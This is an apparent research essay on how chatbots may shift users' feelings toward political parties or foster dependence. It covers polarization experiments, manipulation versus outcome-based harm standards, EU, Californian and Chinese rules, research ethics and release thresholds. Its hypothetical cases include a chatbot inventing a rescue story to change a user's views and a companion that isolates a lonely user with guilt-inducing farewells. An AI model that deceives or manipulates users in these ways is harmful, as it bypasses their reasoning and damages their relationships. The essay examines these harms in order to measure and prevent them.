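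Campos and Federico cite an exception to the mostly negative evidence, Kingzette and colleagues (2021), who used surveys to argue that hostile partisans support limits on government power while the other party is in office and oppose them while their own party is. If so, an experiment that averages over Democrats and Republicans could miss an effect, because hostility would raise support for those limits in one party and lower it in the other. But surveys that compare people who already differ in hostility can't show that hostility is the cause.

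Evidence from other countries is more worrying. The University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* describes an experiment with about 18,000 people in nine democracies. One group read that supporters of their favourite and least favourite parties have a lot in common, then listed at least three similarities. In several countries, this made people feel 3 to 10 points warmer toward the group they disliked. Across the whole sample, it also made them less willing to avoid opponents or discriminate against them, and more supportive of opponents' right to stand in elections. Support for aggression didn't change. In the United States, warmth rose by about 3 points, which was not quite statistically significant, and the other outcomes showed no clear effect.

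The researchers conclude that too much polarization is dangerous. That goes somewhat further than the experiment supports, because thinking about similarities could make people fairer without making them warmer. In France and Brazil, some other outcomes improved although warmth barely changed.

Researchers who find a 3-degree drop in warmth in an American study have to ask directly about election rules and undemocratic candidates before they can claim damage to democracy. Avoidance and distrust follow dislike more reliably, and they can be harmful even if elections are unaffected, for example to Ruth's Democratic neighbour if she stops speaking to him.

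### When colder or angrier is reasonable

The Polarization Research Lab's *Election 2024 Report* found that Democrats rated other Democrats at 75.9 degrees after the election. If that rating fell to 65 because Democrats' leaders had let them down, the polarization index for Democrats would fall by almost 11 points. The change might be harmful if people gave up on politics, or beneficial if they stopped excusing their own side's failures.

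Anger is just as ambiguous. If a chatbot tells Ruth, correctly, that two officials in her county struck eligible voters off the register, she ought to be angry, and a chatbot that calmed her might do more harm than one that left her furious. Evaluators can check whether what the chatbot said was true, and whether her anger is directed at the officials responsible or has spread into contempt for every Democrat in Ohio, which the news wouldn't justify.

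Dislike of a whole party can also be principled. Someone who dislikes a party because it wants to take away their right to vote isn't making a mistake that a chatbot should correct. Evaluators therefore shouldn't treat 50 degrees, or any other rating, as the healthy one.

### Was she manipulated, or is she worse off?

One way to judge whether a change is harmful is to look at how it came about. El-Sayed and Brown (2024) distinguish rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts and sound reasoning, from manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents information. On this view, a chatbot wrongs people when it bypasses their reasoning, regardless of the outcome.

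Suppose a chatbot invents a story about a Democrat who pulled a Republican's child from a river, and Ruth warms to Democrats by 10 degrees. She might be happier and kinder, but she has been deceived and would have good reason to object if she found out. A process standard accounts for that objection because it judges how the change was produced. The company also doesn't have to decide how much Ruth should like Democrats, which is none of its business. And testers can look for lies and pressure before release, without waiting a year to see how users' lives turn out.

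Feelings seldom come from arguments. People warm to a friendly voice or a moving true story, and it would be absurd to call all of that manipulation. Counting manipulative tactics doesn't show whether a change is harmful either, since in DeepMind's policy studies the model that used far more of them was no more persuasive.

The other way is to ask whether anyone ends up worse off. Suppose Owen's companion never lies to him, never makes him feel guilty for leaving and often reminds him that it is software. After a year he has stopped seeing his friends, and he wishes he hadn't. A judge could read every message and find no manipulation, but an outcome standard still counts this as harm. It also gives the company a reason to prevent harm it never intended.

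But "worse off" is hard to define. El-Sayed and Brown's map of harms includes psychological, political, autonomy, economic and physical harm, and a chatbot could reduce one while increasing another. Asking users may not settle the question, because someone who depends on an AI companion may be quite content, at least until it disappears. Under an outcome standard, the story about the river can also be acceptable as long as everyone gets along better.

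Neither standard can replace the other, and a company should have to fix a chatbot that fails either one. For the invented story, the company should stop the model from lying. For Owen, it may need to change how often the companion starts conversations or how it responds when he mentions his friends.

Researchers can get some evidence of how a change came about by telling participants at the end of a study exactly what the chatbot did, then asking them to rate the other party again. If the change persists, participants at least don't reject it once they know where it came from. This doesn't prove that they reasoned their way to it, because people are poor judges of what influenced them and may not want to admit that a chatbot fooled them.

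### What the law requires

None of the rules below requires a company to test whether its product changes how users feel about a political party or group. The rules on companion chatbots come closer, because they make companies look for distress or dependence in individual users.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out four conditions, all of which must hold:

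- Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
- The resulting behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

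The ban therefore depends on both the method used and its outcome. If a chatbot lies to Ruth and she only feels colder toward Democrats, the ban probably doesn't apply, because she hasn't decided or done anything. If the lie makes her cut off her Democratic sister, regulators would still have to show significant harm and a plausible causal link. A randomised experiment would be good evidence of this link, but the Act doesn't require one.

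Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes techniques that impair a person's autonomy and free choice. It covers harms that build up over time, even if the company didn't intend them. Both points matter for AI companions, whose effects may take months to appear.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, and its safety chapter is for developers of the most capable models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists harmful manipulation among the four risks that these developers must always assess. The code describes this risk as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs. A developer could therefore run a persuasion evaluation without asking how anyone felt. Some details are still open. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes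 a meeting where the companies that signed the code were working out which realistic scenarios to test.

California's law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243 of 2025, is mainly about suicide and children. Companies need a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and at least every three hours they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. From July 2027, they must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. They must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation, but the law doesn't require them to measure loneliness or dependence.

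Xin (2026) argues in *价值嵌入与程序防御* that American laws intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide and otherwise let users decide how close they get to a chatbot, while China's draft rules also tried to protect users' real relationships. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the draft directed companies to assess users' emotions and dependence on the product, provided that they protected users' privacy.

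The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026. They ban companies from inducing emotional dependence and damaging users' real relationships, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). If a user shows extreme emotions, the chatbot must produce calming content and encourage them to seek help. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the company must display reminders that the content comes from an AI, and further reminders after every two hours of continuous use. Companies must also file safety assessments before launch and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

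These duties assume that companies can recognise dependence, but the law firm's summary gives no scale or cut-off for it. The summary also doesn't include the general duty to assess every user's emotions. Even a perfect test for dependence would not show whether the chatbot caused it.

### Harms that researchers may not cause

Most of the evidence comes from studies that try to produce harmless changes, such as making people like their opponents more, because few ethics boards object to them. Researchers can't freely try to make people hateful or make a lonely person dependent on a chatbot.

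Broockman and colleagues' game mostly reduced people's hostility toward the other party and did little to increase it, so their results don't show what would happen if an AI made people much more hostile. An increase in hostility could have a larger effect than a decrease, because someone who already accepts election results can't become much more accepting but could become much less so.

The nine-country experiment did test an exercise that could increase hostility. A third group read that the two parties' supporters have very little in common and then listed differences. At the end, the researchers told everyone that political camps often share goals, to limit any harm. The differences exercise didn't make people more hostile, and in some countries it left them slightly warmer. Perhaps they had already heard so much about division that one more reminder made no difference.

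Short, mild exposures are still the most controlled option. An experiment in Chile before the 2022 vote on a new constitution used an unobtrusive prompt to raise polarization briefly. With chatbots, researchers could use true but critical material, exclude people in distress, and check a few days later that feelings have recovered. Explaining the experiment at the end isn't enough by itself, because a message's emotional effect can persist after people learn it was part of an experiment. Because these exposures are kept short and mild for safety, researchers can learn little from them about the effects of a year of daily use.

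Natural experiments can cover longer and harsher exposures, since the researchers don't cause them. For example, a researcher could compare users' loneliness before and after China's new rules brought in two-hour reminders, with users of chatbots the rules don't cover as a comparison group. Sudden outages and model updates offer similar opportunities. But something else may change in the same week. If a company adds the reminders and a calmer model on the same day, researchers can't tell which one helped.

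Data from deployed products include the heavy and vulnerable users whom trials leave out. Switching off a suspect feature, such as guilt-inducing farewells, for a random half of users is easier to defend than adding a harmful one. But the other half keeps the feature during the test, so the test should be short and stop early if the harm is clear. Outside researchers also need access to the data, because a company that alone decides what to measure and publish has a reason to stop looking once the results are good.

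### From an average to a decision

An average effect of 1 degree is usually trivial for one person. Whether the effect matters for a product depends on how many people use the product and how often, how long the effect lasts, and whether a few people account for most of it.

Frequency can matter more than the size of the effect. Suppose each chat cools someone by 4 degrees and half of what remains fades every two days. If every chat has the same effect, the average cooling over time is:

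average cooling = cooling per chat × half-life ÷ (0.69 × days between chats)

This gives 4 × 2 ÷ (0.69 × 7), or about 1.7 degrees, for someone who chats once a week, and about 11.6 degrees for someone who chats every day. The daily figure is probably too high, because people get used to a chatbot and ratings can't fall below 0. But a study of single chats would measure the same 4-degree change for both users, so researchers need to test repeated use before a company offers the product to daily users.

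The next step is to look for people whose ratings changed a lot. In a hypothetical four-week trial, 3,000 people discuss politics with a new chatbot and 3,000 discuss the same subjects with a neutral one. By the end, 9 per cent of the first group rate the other party's voters at least 15 degrees lower than they did at the start, compared with 6 per cent of the second. Ratings fluctuate, so 6 per cent of the first group would have shown a drop this large anyway. The new chatbot accounts for the other 3 per cent, or about one extra case for every 33 users. Among 10 million similar users, that would be 300,000 people.

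This is a net figure. The chatbot may have caused large drops in warmth in more than 3 in 100 people while preventing some in others, so researchers should also report large rises.

Before the trial, the company and an outside panel agreed how much change they would tolerate. They compare the whole 95% interval with that threshold:

| Outcome, compared with the neutral chatbot | Threshold | Result (95% interval) | Decision |
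|---|---|---|---|
| Average cooling toward the other party's voters | 2 degrees | 1.0 (0.4 to 1.6) | Acceptable |
| Extra people who cool by 15 degrees or more | 1 in 100 | 3 in 100 (1.7 to 4.3) | Change the chatbot |
| Extra people who refuse to talk to an opponent | 3 in 100 | 2 in 100 (−0.4 to 4.4) | Collect more data |

A company that looked only at the first row would release the chatbot. The second row is a good reason not to, unless the large drops were a fair response to true information. The panel should check the transcripts for that using a rule it also wrote in advance, because otherwise someone could always argue afterwards that users were right to be angry.

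Thresholds should be stricter for products with more users and for worse harms. One extra case in 100 means 10 people in a pilot of 1,000 and 100,000 people in a product with 10 million users. For cooler feelings, a company can reasonably wait to act until the whole interval is past the threshold. For suicidal thoughts, it should pause the release on much weaker evidence, because a false alarm would delay the release by only a few weeks.
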